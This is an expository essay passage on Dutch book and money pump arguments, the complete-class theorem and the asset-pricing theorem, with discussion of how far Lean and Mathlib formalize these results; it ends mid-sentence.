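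An agent whose quotient for rain is 0 will sell a bet on rain for nothing, then lose 1 if it rains and break even if it doesn't. This isn't a Dutch book by the definition above, because the agent doesn't lose in every state. The quotient also matches a probability distribution, one that gives rain probability 0. A stricter standard also excludes bets that can lose and cannot gain. An agent meets this standard only if its quotients match a distribution that gives every possible state a positive probability.

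Authors sometimes switch between these standards without saying so. Albanese first defines coherence as the absence of a gain that is "sure and positive", but his theorem excludes any gain that is never negative and sometimes positive. Doty's introduction uses "pure arbitrages" for strategies that never lose and sometimes win, but his main arbitrage theorem requires a profit in every possibility. He also recommends a test for arbitrage that checks only whether the worst payoff is at least zero, so a strategy with no orders would pass. His theorems are correct as stated, but a reader who relied on his comments could apply the wrong one.

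### Bets taken together

The agent with two quotients of 0.6 must buy both bets to lose 0.20 for certain, but the quotients show only that it would buy either one on its own. The argument therefore also assumes that bets acceptable individually are acceptable together, which is called the package assumption.

An agent could reasonably reject this. Suppose it has paid 0.60 for the bet on rain. Adding a bet on no rain would guarantee winnings of exactly 1, so the agent declines to pay another 0.60 because it would lock in a loss. It would have paid 0.60 for the same bet if it had held nothing else. The bookmaker can't exploit this agent, even though the agent's prices for the two bets taken singly add up to 1.20.

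The package assumption is also uncomfortably close to the argument's conclusion. When two events exclude each other, a pair of bets on them pays the same as one bet on "one or the other". Suppose an agent values every package at the sum of the prices of its parts, and values packages with the same payoffs equally. Then its quotient for "one or the other" must be the sum of the two separate quotients. This is the additivity axiom, and deriving it this way requires no premise about losing money.

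Small stakes weaken some objections to the assumption. A person may be unable to afford both bets, or may value a second dollar less than the first, and neither matters much when the stakes are a few cents. But the agent that declined the second bet did so because of how the two payoffs combine, which is the same at any scale.

The theorem's formula for the total gain adds up the bets, which hides the package assumption. Doty requires that the orders in a strategy are "matched atomically", so that either all of them go through or none do. This protects a trader from being left with half a position, but it is a condition on the exchange and implies nothing about which combinations of bets a person would accept. A formal version of the whole argument could start from a set of gambles that the agent finds acceptable and state as a separate hypothesis that the sum of two acceptable gambles is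 acceptable. Readers who doubt the package assumption could then dispute that hypothesis directly.

### Hájek's good books

The philosopher Alan Hájek used the sure gain from a reversed Dutch book to make the opposite argument. Only an agent whose betting quotients violate the axioms can find such a "good book" at those quotients. If exposure to a sure loss is a reason to obey the axioms, access to a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to violate them.

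Hájek himself replies by changing which bets the agent accepts. The original argument considers only fair bets, whose price equals the agent's quotient. But an agent that would pay 0.50 for a bet would surely also pay 0.40. Hájek therefore restates the theorem for bets that are fair or favourable, meaning that the agent buys at or below its quotient and sells at or above it.

The restatement removes the symmetry because good books are now available to every agent. An agent with quotients of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for no rain can buy both bets at 0.40 each, if someone offers them, for a sure profit of 0.20. Sure losses remain confined to agents that violate the axioms. If an agent obeys them, every fair-or-favourable bet has a non-negative expected payoff by its own probabilities, so no combination of such bets can lose in every state. An agent that violates them can still face a sure loss because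 it still accepts fair bets.

Doty's definitions suit this version well because each order has its own price. To formalize the positive half, one would assume that the agent's probability is at least the price for each bid and at most the price for each ask. The expected payoff is then non-negative, and `coherence_correspondence` rules out a sure loss.

This answers the objection to the theorem, but an agent can still refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that incoherence is much more tightly linked to actual loss when the agent must bet against an opponent who plays optimally. Even then, the agent may have good reason to hold beliefs that differ from the odds it posts. Suppose it has no idea whether some complicated sentence is a logical truth. If it is, any betting quotient below 1 exposes the agent to a sure loss, yet confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable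 than certainty. Given Doty's point about coNP-hardness, an agent with limited computing time will often be in this position.

### The same theorem in finance

In finance, an arbitrage is a portfolio that costs nothing, never loses and sometimes gains. The fundamental theorem of asset pricing states that a market has no arbitrage exactly when some probability distribution gives every possible state a positive probability and makes every asset's expected gain zero, after subtracting interest on the money invested. This looks very similar to the Dutch book theorem. But Doty calls the connection between his own results and the asset-pricing theorem "purely superficial", because the asset-pricing theorem assumes an idealized market with a single price for each asset, whereas he models individual orders with separate bid and ask prices.

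Albanese takes the opposite view of the Dutch book theorem itself, treating it and the one-period asset-pricing theorem as a single result about finite-dimensional spaces that can be read as a statement about beliefs or about prices. A bet on Aᵢ at price qᵢ is an asset whose gain is 1[Aᵢ] − qᵢ. Its expected gain is zero exactly when the distribution gives Aᵢ probability qᵢ. With that substitution, the finite asset-pricing theorem becomes the Dutch book theorem under the stricter standard, which excludes bets that can lose and cannot gain.

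The two positions are compatible. Doty compares asset pricing with a theorem about one strategy at a time, and the resemblance is limited. But the asset-pricing theorem provides a single distribution for all portfolios, which his entry lacks.

The finite theorem has a machine-checked proof. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho 2026) describes several versions in a Lean library of mathematical finance. The relevant one, `hasEMM_multi_iff_not_hasArbitrage`, covers finitely many assets, finitely many states and a single period. Its proof treats the gains of all portfolios as a subspace of the space of payoffs. If there is no arbitrage, this subspace does not meet the set of probability vectors, and Mathlib's Hahn–Banach theorem gives a hyperplane that separates them. The hyperplane's coefficients are all positive, and rescaling them gives the required probabilities.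 Coelho reports that the proofs contain no `sorry` and use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Although a search for "Dutch book" would not find it, this theorem is closer to de Finetti's static theorem than Doty's, which had seemed to be the nearest formal result. Meeting the stricter standard still requires substituting 1[Aᵢ] − qᵢ for each asset's gain and restating the result for bets.

The version about sure losses needs one more argument. Suppose no combination of bets at the agent's quotients wins in every state, but some combination never loses and sometimes wins. Discard the states in which it wins, and repeat this among the remaining states for as long as such a combination exists. This cannot use up all the states, because adding a large enough multiple of the earlier bets to the latest ones would then give a combination that wins in every state. When the process stops, the asset-pricing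 theorem gives positive probabilities for the remaining states, and the discarded ones get probability 0. For the agent with a quotient of 0 for rain, the procedure discards the rainy state and gives the dry one probability 1.

Coelho credits an earlier Lean development by Nagy with the case of one asset and two states, which is the market for a single bet. That market has no arbitrage exactly when the quotient lies strictly between 0 and 1. Coelho searched in October 2026 and found no other machine-checked proof that went beyond this case. But Albanese's book, whose preface is also dated October 2026, reports a Lean check of the one-period theorem and the convex geometry behind it.

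Albanese's proof on paper gives an algorithm that searches for the closest approximation to a solution, much as the geometric proof above uses the closest point in the hull. The algorithm ends after finitely many steps with either the probabilities or a combination of bets that refutes the quotients. His Lean proof uses a separation theorem instead, so it establishes that one or the other exists without computing it. A formalized algorithm would be more useful for testing an actual list of quotients.

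According to its page, Coelho's library *formal-mathfin* has 804 results, 766 of them with full proofs. The page separately labels those that prove less than their names suggest. One of the fully proved results, about coherent risk measures, bears on the package assumption. A coherent risk measure assigns each uncertain liability an amount of money, which can be read as the lowest payment for which an agent would take on the liability. By definition, the amount for two liabilities together is no more than the sum of their separate amounts. On this reading, an agent that would accept each liability for a certain payment would accept both for the two payments combined. This is a one-sided package assumption, stated here as an explicit hypothesis.

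The conclusion is also weaker than de Finetti's. Coelho proves that the agent's price for a liability is the highest expected loss over a set of probability distributions, which may contain more than one. Suppose an agent will sell a bet on rain for 0.60 and a bet on no rain for 0.60, but will pay only 0.40 for either. A bookmaker who buys both bets pays 1.20 and gets back 1, and one who sells both collects 0.80 and owes 1, so the bookmaker loses 0.20 either way. The agent's prices are the highest and lowest expected values of each bet when the probability of rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The original Dutch book against quotients of 0.6 therefore depends on the agent's willingness to buy at its selling price, which the definition of a betting quotient assumes.

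## The complete-class theorem and the parts of it in Mathlib

When there are finitely many states of the world, the separation argument that produces the stakes for a Dutch book also shows that every admissible decision rule minimizes average risk under some prior probability distribution over those states. Mathlib has the separation theorem, and by June 2026 it also had definitions of average risk and Bayes estimators. Its decision-theory files did not define admissibility, so anyone who wants to state the complete-class theorem there has to define it first.

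### The finite theorem and its proof

Suppose the inspector tests a single item before accepting or rejecting the batch. The item fails the test with probability 0.1 if the batch is sound and 0.6 if it is faulty. The loss is 10 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The inspector has four possible non-randomized rules.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is sound | Risk if the batch is faulty |
|---|---|---|
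| Always accept | 0 | 10 |
| Accept if the item passes | 1 | 4 |
| Accept if the item fails | 9 | 6 |
| Always reject | 10 | 0 |

Each rule's risks are the coordinates of a point. The inspector can also pick one of the four rules at random, which makes the risk in each state a weighted average of the four risks in that column. The risk set contains the points for all the rules, including randomized ones. Here it is a parallelogram with the four rules at its corners. A risk set with randomized rules is always convex, because randomizing between two rules gives a point on the line segment between their points.

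Now suppose there are k states and an admissible rule has risks r = (r₁, …, rₖ). Under a prior p = (p₁, …, pₖ), its average risk is p·r = p₁r₁ + … + pₖrₖ. The theorem is that for some prior p,

p·r ≤ p·y for every point y in the risk set,

which means that the rule is a Bayes decision rule for p.

Let Q be the set of points x with xᵢ < rᵢ for every i. Q is convex, and it does not meet the risk set, because a rule with risks in Q would be strictly better than the admissible rule in every state. A hyperplane therefore separates the two sets. Its coefficients p₁, …, pₖ are not all zero, and p·x ≤ p·y for every x in Q and every y in the risk set.

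None of these coefficients is negative. If p₁ were negative, lowering x₁ would keep x in Q and make p·x arbitrarily large, but p·x can never exceed p·r because r belongs to the risk set. The coefficients therefore have a positive sum, and dividing by it turns them into probabilities. Letting x approach r then gives p·r ≤ p·y, as required.

In the inspector's problem, the rule "accept if the item passes" is Bayes for any prior that gives a sound batch a probability between 4/13 and 6/7. Below 4/13, always rejecting is better, and above 6/7, always accepting is better. The opposite rule, "accept if the item fails", has higher risk in both states and is not Bayes for any prior.

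The proof needs only a condition weaker than admissibility, namely that no other rule is strictly better in every state. Conversely, no rule can be strictly better than a Bayes rule in every state, since its average risk would then be lower too. So with finitely many states, a rule is Bayes for some prior exactly when no other rule is strictly better in every state. In the slides for a talk, *On Extended Admissible Decision Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, Duanmu (2021) attributes a result of this kind to Wald. That result assumes "extended admissibility", which means that no other rule is better by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. With finitely many states, this is equivalent to the condition above, because the smallest of finitely many positive improvements is still positive.

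### Randomized rules and expected loss

The theorem is false without randomized rules. Suppose there are two states and three rules, with risks (0, 4), (4, 0) and (3, 3). Neither of the first two rules dominates the third, so the third is admissible. Under a prior that gives the first state probability p, the average risks are 4(1 − p), 4p and 3. The smaller of the first two is at most 2 for every p, so the third rule is not Bayes for any prior.

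If the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two rules, it has a fourth rule with risk (2, 2). This dominates (3, 3), so the third rule is no longer a counterexample. An agent that cannot randomize may reasonably keep the third rule, and the theorem does not give it a prior.

Randomizing with a coin is unnecessary in some problems. Suppose the loss is the squared error of an estimate, and a rule tosses a fair coin to choose between the estimates 2 and 4. Always estimating 3 lowers the expected loss by exactly 1, whatever the true value is. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, prove more generally that if the loss is a convex function of the action, replacing a random choice among finitely many rules with the average of their actions never increases the risk. The inspector can't average the actions, because there is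 no action halfway between accepting a batch and rejecting it.

The comparison between (2, 2) and (3, 3) also assumes that risk is expected loss. If the risks in the example are certain losses, the third rule always gives a loss of 3, while the coin toss gives a loss of either 0 or 4, so its expected loss is 2. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Risk of a statistical procedure* defines the risk of a randomized rule as a double integral, which averages the loss over the possible data and over the rule's own random choices.

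An agent could judge rules by the 75th percentile of the loss instead of the mean. It would then score the coin toss at 4 in both states and prefer the third rule. In the lecture slides *Theory of Statistical Inference*, Evans (2026) mentions a quantile such as the median as an alternative and marks the usual choice of the mean with "(arbitrary?)".

The complete-class theorem assumes that an agent minimizes expected loss when it knows the probabilities, and extends this to states whose probabilities it doesn't know. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem could justify that assumption, with the loss as a negative utility. But its axioms include completeness and independence, so using it means assuming expected utility for known probabilities before applying the complete-class theorem.

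### Bayes rules that another rule dominates

Every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior, but not every Bayes rule is admissible. Suppose the risk set is the square [1, 2] × [0, 1] and the prior gives the first state probability 1. The average risk is then the risk in the first state, so every point on the left edge of the square is Bayes, including (1, 1). But the point (1, 0) has the same risk in the first state and a lower risk in the second, so it dominates (1, 1).

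van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, states the complete-class theorem without this qualification, and without a proof: a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior. The paper mostly assumes finite sets, but this does not exclude the counterexample. Four actions with losses (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), together with data that carry no information, produce exactly this square.

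Whether the theorem is correct depends on whether the definition of admissibility uses `<` or `≤`. If a rule is inadmissible only when another has strictly lower risk in every state, the "if and only if" holds, by the equivalence proved above. It fails under the usual definition, which allows ties in some states. Van Rooyen's definition also requires "strict inequality for at least one" state, which would be redundant if every inequality were strict, so the usual definition is probably the intended one. Using `<` instead of `≤` in a Lean definition would make the full equivalence provable, but "admissible" would then cover rules that others dominate.

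Two extra conditions make a Bayes rule admissible. *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2026), a paper on random networks, lists both among its classical facts:

- The Bayes rule is unique for its prior. A rule that dominated it would have an average risk at least as low, and so would be a second Bayes rule.
- There are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them a positive probability. A dominating rule would be strictly better in some state, and that state's positive weight would make its average risk strictly lower.

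The second condition gives one half of a corrected "if and only if". *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) quotes a theorem that gives the other half. If there are finitely many states, and every available rule is a random choice among finitely many pure rules, then every admissible rule is Bayes for a prior that is positive everywhere. Under these assumptions, a rule is therefore admissible if and only if it is Bayes for such a prior.

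Linear-programming duality gives a short proof. Among points y of the risk set with yᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every i, maximize the total improvement (r₁ − y₁) + … + (rₖ − yₖ). Since r is admissible, the maximum is 0. By duality there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

(1 + λ₁)(r₁ − y₁) + … + (1 + λₖ)(rₖ − yₖ) ≤ 0

for every y in the risk set, whether or not y satisfies the constraints. The weights 1 + λᵢ are all positive, and dividing them by their sum gives the prior. Lean Pool already has linear-programming duality, so this may be the easiest form of the theorem to formalize.

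The restriction to finitely many pure rules is necessary. Suppose the risk set is the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Its leftmost point, (1, 2), is admissible, because every other point of the disc has higher risk in the first state. But (1, 2) is Bayes only for the prior (1, 0). If the second state has any positive probability, moving a short way down the edge of the disc lowers the average risk.

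*The Bayesian Way* (2025) claims, more loosely than van Rooyen, that every Bayes estimator with finite average risk is admissible under "standard regularity conditions". The conditions it names are a well-specified parameter space, a continuous loss function and an integrable risk. The four-action problem meets all three on any ordinary reading.

### When the Bayes rules form a complete class

The finite theorem does not guarantee that any admissible rules exist. Duanmu and Roy give an example with a single state, in which the agent chooses a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and loses that amount. Choosing half as much is always better, so no rule is admissible and no rule is Bayes. It is then vacuously true that every admissible rule is Bayes.

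A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule in it. It is essentially complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule in it has no greater risk in any state. In the example, the class of Bayes rules is empty, so it is neither. This matters to anyone using the theorem as advice, because the finite theorem implies that each non-Bayes rule is dominated, but only completeness guarantees that a *Bayes* rule dominates it.

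With finitely many states, it is enough for the risk set to be bounded below and closed from below. The closure of the risk set consists of its points and all their limits. A point of the closure is a lower boundary point if no other point of the closure is at least as low in every coordinate. The risk set is closed from below if it contains all its lower boundary points. The risk set in the one-state example is not closed from below, because its only lower boundary point is 0, which no choice attains.

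The proof starts from any rule, with risks r. The points y of the enlarged set with yᵢ ≤ rᵢ for every i form a closed and bounded set, so one of them has the smallest sum of coordinates. No other point of the enlarged set is at least as low in every coordinate, since its sum would be smaller, so this point is a lower boundary point. It therefore belongs to the risk set, and a rule with those risks is admissible. If the original rule was not admissible, this one dominates it, so the admissible rules form a complete class. By the finite theorem they are all Bayes, so the larger class of Bayes rules is also complete.

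An agent with finitely many pure rules, like the inspector, meets both conditions because its risk set is the convex hull of finitely many points, which is bounded and closed. A formal proof for this case would not need to assume either condition.

### Infinitely many states

When the state space is infinite, an admissible rule may not be Bayes, even in ordinary statistical problems. Suppose a statistician sees one observation X from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean θ, and estimates θ under squared error loss. The obvious estimate, X itself, has risk 1 for every θ. It is admissible, but Duanmu and Roy note that it is not Bayes for any prior.

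This does not contradict Wald's theorems, because their conditions exclude the problem. In one version that Duanmu and Roy state for a single round of data, the possible states must form a closed and bounded subset of a Euclidean space. The probability density of the data must be continuous in the data and the state together, and the loss must be continuous in the state. The set of actions must be compact in a suitable sense, and every prior must have a unique Bayes solution. The Bayes rules are then all admissible and form an essentially complete class. The first condition fails if the state is an unknown mean that can be any real number. Wald called the conditions of his 1947 theorem weak, whereas Duanmu and Roy call those of a closely related theorem of his "quite strong".

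The estimate X is nevertheless close to being Bayes. If the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance K, the Bayes estimate is KX/(K + 1), which is closer to 0 than X. Its average risk is K/(K + 1), while that of X is 1, so the gap is 1/(K + 1). As K grows, the Bayes estimates approach X and the gap approaches zero. But the priors do not approach a probability distribution, because the probability of every bounded interval approaches zero.

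Statisticians have extended the notion of a Bayes rule to include such cases. Wald himself considered rules whose average risk comes within any chosen margin of the minimum, under a prior that may depend on the margin. Another approach uses "improper priors", such as the measure that gives every interval of the real line its length, whose total is infinite. Duanmu and Roy also state a theorem on limits. If the densities are strictly positive, the actions form a closed convex set, and the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without bound, every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules for priors on finite sets of states. (The theorem also requires a mild form of continuity for the loss.)

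A limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible, however. Suppose the statistician now estimates d unknown means at once, from one observation of each, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Estimating each mean by its own observation has risk d, and it is again a limit of the Bayes estimates for wider and wider normal priors. Charles Stein showed that it is inadmissible when d is at least 3. The James–Stein estimator, whose risk *The Bayesian Way* compares with the usual one, multiplies all the observations by

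1 − (d − 2)/|X|²,

where |X|² is the sum of their squares. Its risk is lower for every possible set of true means. With ten means that are all in fact zero, the risk falls from 10 to 2. The means may concern quite unrelated quantities, and the improvement is in the total error, so the error for a particular mean may increase.

Duanmu and Roy recover an exact theorem by using nonstandard analysis, which extends the real numbers with infinite numbers and infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than every positive real). Their theorem covers all rules with finite risk in every state and assumes neither compactness nor continuity. They prove that a rule is extended admissible if and only if, for some prior in the enlarged number system, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the best that any ordinary rule achieves.

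The proof extends the finite argument using nonstandard analysis, which provides infinite sets that obey the same basic laws as finite sets. One such set contains all the ordinary states, and a hyperplane can separate the corresponding risk set from the points that are better by a fixed margin. Duanmu's slides sketch the last step, in which there is a separating hyperplane for each margin 1/n and a principle called saturation then gives a single hyperplane that works for all of them.

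In the normal problem, one can take a normal prior with infinite variance K. The gap 1/(K + 1) is then infinitesimal, so the estimate X meets the condition. With ten means, the gap is 10/(K + 1), which is still infinitesimal, so X meets the condition even though it is inadmissible. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about extended admissibility. The James–Stein estimator's advantage over X shrinks towards zero as the true means move away from 0, so it does not improve on X by any fixed amount in every state.

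Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser later characterized admissibility itself. When the agent can randomize among its rules, an ordinary rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes among the ordinary rules for a nonstandard prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. Here the average risk must be exactly minimal, with no infinitesimal margin. The proof applies the version of the finite theorem with everywhere-positive priors to the infinite sets that behave like finite ones, so formalizing it would require formalizing that finite theorem first.

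Duanmu and Roy also derive a result without infinitesimals. If the states form a compact Hausdorff space (such as a closed, bounded subset of Euclidean space) and every risk function is continuous, a rule is extended admissible if and only if it is Bayes for an ordinary prior. This is the same equivalence as in the finite case, and it would be a natural second target for a formalization. Van Rooyen defends working with finite sets by arguing that a digital computer has only finitely many states. That is a good reason to treat a program's observations and actions as finite, but the unknown quantities outside the computer may still be continuous.

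### What Mathlib contains

Mathlib treats decision problems in three files. Mathlib's *Risk of an estimator* represents a problem by a set of states, a distribution of the data for each state, and a loss that can be any number from 0 to infinity. An estimator is a kernel, which gives a distribution over actions for each possible observation, so the definitions cover randomized rules from the start. Four names do most of the work:

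| Name in Mathlib | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `avgRisk` | The average risk of one estimator under a prior |
| `bayesRisk` | The infimum of the average risks of all estimators under that prior |
| `minimaxRisk` | The infimum, over all estimators, of an estimator's highest risk in any state |
| `IsBayesEstimator` | The property of attaining the Bayes risk for a given prior |

The risk function has no name of its own, but according to the file's notes, lemma names use "risk" for the integral that defines it.

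Mathlib's *Basic properties of the risk of an estimator* proves that the Bayes risk for any prior is at most the minimax risk. The proof is easy because an average over the states cannot exceed the maximum. The file also proves that adding noise to the data never lowers the Bayes risk (a data-processing inequality). It does not prove that the highest Bayes risk over all priors often equals the minimax risk; its notes of 21 June 2026 list that theorem as unfinished.

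The three rules with risks (0, 4), (4, 0) and (3, 3) show that this equality can fail without randomization. Among the pure rules, the lowest worst-case risk is 3, while the lowest average risk is at most 2 under every prior. Adding the coin toss lowers the minimax risk to 2, and the two quantities become equal.

A proof of the equality for finitely many states would nearly prove the finite complete-class theorem. Take a rule with finite risks r₁, …, rₖ such that no other rule is strictly better in every state. Choose a number C at least as large as every rᵢ, and add C − rᵢ to every loss in state i. The rule now has risk C in every state, and every other rule has risk at least C in some state, so the minimax risk is C. If some prior also has Bayes risk C, the rule is Bayes for that prior. It was also Bayes for that prior before the change, because the added amounts raise every rule's average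 risk equally. The added amounts are never negative, so the new losses still fit Mathlib's definition.

Mathlib's *Bayes estimator* covers finding a Bayes rule by updating the prior on the data and choosing an action that minimizes the expected loss under the updated distribution. The file proves that such an estimator attains the Bayes risk if the choice of action is a measurable function of the data. When the set of possible observations is infinite, such a function may be hard to construct even if every observation has a best action. The notes of 19 June 2026 leave this to future theorems on measurable selection. The problem does not arise for the inspector, who sees only "pass" or "fail", because every function on a finite set of observations like this is measurable.

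None of the three files defines dominance or admissibility. Both definitions would be short, since they only compare risk functions state by state. But getting the intended theorem from them and `IsBayesEstimator` would require further hypotheses.

First, the prior must be a probability distribution. `IsBayesEstimator` accepts any measure, including the one that assigns 0 to every set of states. Under this measure every estimator has average risk 0 and so attains the Bayes risk. The statement "every admissible estimator is a Bayes estimator for some measure" would then have a trivial proof that doesn't use admissibility. The proof on paper excludes this case by showing that the coefficients have a positive sum. Improper priors cause a similar problem. In the normal problem with the length measure as the prior, every estimator has infinite average risk, so every estimator again satisfies the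 definition.

The second hypothesis, which Duanmu and Roy include, is that every rule has finite risk. Without it, the finite-state theorem can fail. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) allows infinite risk to include the logarithmic loss, under which a forecaster who gives an event probability 0 loses an infinite amount if it happens. To see how the theorem can fail, take the disc around (2, 2) and add a rule with risk (0, ∞). The point (1, 2) is still admissible, because the new rule, and any random choice that includes it, has infinite risk in the second state. But under the prior (1, 0), the new rule has average risk 0, since an infinite loss in a state of probability 0 contributes nothing to Mathlib's integral. For every other prior, some point of the disc has a lower average risk than (1, 2), so (1, 2) is no longer Bayes for any prior.

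Later versions of Mathlib may have filled some of these gaps. Two short searches for admissibility and complete-class results in Lean on 4 December 2026 found none. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (2026) describes a library about how well estimates from samples generalize, and FormalSLT's *formal slt* covers similar topics. The closest result in another Lean project is a lower bound on the worst-case risk of estimators in large samples, from *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026). This bound does not establish which rules are admissible.

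### What the theorem takes as given

*Bayes with No Shame* defines a decision problem by its possible states, the actions, the loss function, the possible data and the probabilities of the data in each state. The complete-class theorem takes all of these as inputs and gives a prior over the states. It does not derive a utility function, since the loss function already plays that role, or the inspector's figures of 0.1 and 0.6 for a failed test.

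Changing the losses can also change the priors for which a rule is Bayes without changing whether the rule is admissible. Suppose the cost of rejecting a sound batch rises from 10 to 20. Every risk in the "sound" column doubles, which does not change which rules dominate which. But the rule "accept if the item passes" is now Bayes for probabilities of a sound batch between 2/11 and 3/4, instead of between 4/13 and 6/7. An observer who knew only that the inspector's rule was admissible could not tell how much it reflected the inspector's beliefs and how much the relative importance of the two errors. Even an observer who knew the losses would learn only a range of priors.

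An admissible rule also doesn't have to use the evidence. In the normal problem, the rule that always estimates θ as 7 is admissible, because its risk is 0 when θ is 7 and any rule that matched this would also have to estimate 7 almost always. The corresponding prior gives the value 7 probability 1, and no observation can change it. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser call admissibility an "admittedly weak" criterion.

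The theorem also does not account for how much computation a rule takes. Van Rooyen points out that admissible algorithms may be hard to implement, and considers inadmissible ones worth studying for that reason. One could add a penalty for computation to the loss, but the set of available rules would then have to include only those the agent can run. If the agent cannot randomize among them, that set may not be convex, and its best rule may be like the one with risk (3, 3), which is not Bayes for any prior.

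## Money pumps against cyclic preferences

Money pump arguments are meant to explain what is wrong with an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The complete-class theorem can't explain this because it assumes real-valued losses, which never form such a cycle. Each version of the money pump has its own premises about fees, offers and later choices, and all of them depend on what counts as an outcome.

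Cyclic preferences can arise in ordinary ways. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Wlodek Rabinowicz gives the example of three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball, and a person who can tell two shades apart only if the shades differ enough. Box A has a visibly nicer red than B, B a visibly nicer blue than C, and C a visibly nicer green than A, while each pair of boxes looks the same in the other two colours. If the person prefers the box with the visible advantage in each pair, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

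### The theorem for a myopic chooser

Suppose this person holds A and has m dollars. As in the story of the academic and the dean, an exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and charges a fee of f dollars for each trade. If the person is myopic, they treat each offer as if it were the only one, and accept if they prefer what they would then hold to what they hold now. They make all three trades and end with A and m − 3f dollars.

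Write (X, m) for holding X with m dollars, and X ≻ Y for "the agent strictly prefers X to Y". The theorem has three hypotheses:

- **Outcomes include money.** The agent ranks pairs (X, m), and not only the items A, B and C.
- **Less money is worse.** If m is greater than n, then (X, m) ≻ (X, n).
- **Every strict preference survives some small fee.** For some f > 0 and every m, the agent prefers (C, m − f) to (A, m), (B, m − f) to (C, m), and (A, m − f) to (B, m).

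The words "every m" are necessary because the agent's preferences must stay cyclic as it gets poorer with each trade. It is also not enough to find a separate fee for each trade and then charge the smallest, because an agent that would pay two cents to swap A for C might not pay one cent. Inferring that it would means going from "C for one cent is better than C for two cents" and "C for two cents is better than A" to "C for one cent is better than A". This step uses transitivity, which the proof cannot assume for this agent. A formal proof therefore has to assume a common fee or use three different ones.

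*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids the problem with an exploiter who charges only for the last of three trades. The agent therefore only needs to prefer A⁻ (A minus one small payment) to B.

### Whether a small enough fee exists

The hypothesis about fees does not follow from the other two. An agent could always prefer more money to less, whichever item it holds, and at equal wealth prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It would trade around the cycle for free any number of times, but it would never pay a fee to trade.

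*Money-Pump Arguments* excludes this agent with a principle called Unidimensional Continuity of Preference. If an agent prefers X to Y, there is a version of X that is worse in one respect, such as costing a little money, and that the agent ranks below X but above Y. Gustafsson's reason is that a strict preference must have some margin.

*Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a blog post, objects that the margin may be smaller than any available payment. An exploiter could instead charge a dollar with a tiny probability, and Gustafsson offers a version like this, in which the exploiter may gain nothing but risks nothing. The post argues against such lotteries that arbitrarily small probabilities need not exist, because a physical device has to produce them. It also admits that an agent with such slight preferences is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and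 C. So the objection matters more for the theorem than for practice. If a library represents money in whole cents, the hypothesis fails for an agent whose margin is below a cent. Real numbers remove that difficulty, but the agent that cares about money first still refuses every fee.

*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* argues that a preference doesn't necessarily lead to payment, because it is also connected to hopes, fears and intentions, and could exist without the payment. If a preference only makes payment very likely, a long series of choices will rarely be completed. In the post's example, an agent has 1,000 incoherent degrees of belief, each 99% likely to lead to the matching bet, so the full Dutch book succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

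That calculation is much less damaging to a money pump, since three trades with the same reliability all go through 97% of the time. The post's other point, that bad outcomes may come from how the agent acts on its preferences rather than from the preferences themselves, applies to pumps of any length. A formal statement can't settle which is at fault, but it can define the preference relation and the choice rule separately so that readers can see which one they reject.

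### Cycles that include indifference

Preferences can be intransitive without forming a strict cycle. An agent with A ≻ B ≻ C ∼ A, or with A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, where ∼ denotes indifference, violates transitivity but has no reason to pay to swap A for C, so the pump fails.

Gustafsson turns such preferences into strict cycles by making some options slightly worse. For A ≻ B ∼ C ∼ A, the derivation has four steps:

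1. Choose a payment such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
2. Since C ∼ A and A⁻ is a worse version of A, conclude that C ≻ A⁻.
3. Choose a payment such that C ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻.
4. Since B ∼ C and C⁻ is a worse version of C, conclude that B ≻ C⁻.

The result is the strict cycle B ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. But steps 2 and 4 assume that indifference between two options becomes a strict preference as soon as one of them gets slightly worse, which Gustafsson acknowledges is a special case of transitivity. Someone may be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip costs a dollar.

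His alternative uses three gambles whose prizes depend on which of three events happens.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

Under either pattern of preferences, G₁ is at least as good as G₂ in every event and better in one. The same is true of G₂ over G₃ and of G₃ over G₁. An agent that always prefers a gamble with this advantage therefore has a strict cycle, so steps 2 and 4 are no longer needed.

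*Money pumping*, a post about the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, distinguishes two kinds of pump. It claims that, given its other axioms, immunity to one kind is equivalent to transitivity of weak preference, and immunity to the other is equivalent to transitivity of strict preference.

### Decision trees and foresight

A myopic chooser loses money because it never looks ahead. Philosophers describe agents that look ahead with a decision tree, a diagram of choice points and chance events that shows which later choices and final outcomes each choice can lead to. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it would do at later points and chooses accordingly, using backward induction to work from the last choice to the first. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it, even at points where it would otherwise have chosen differently.

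The exploiter now announces all three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the trading. A sophisticated chooser reasons as follows:

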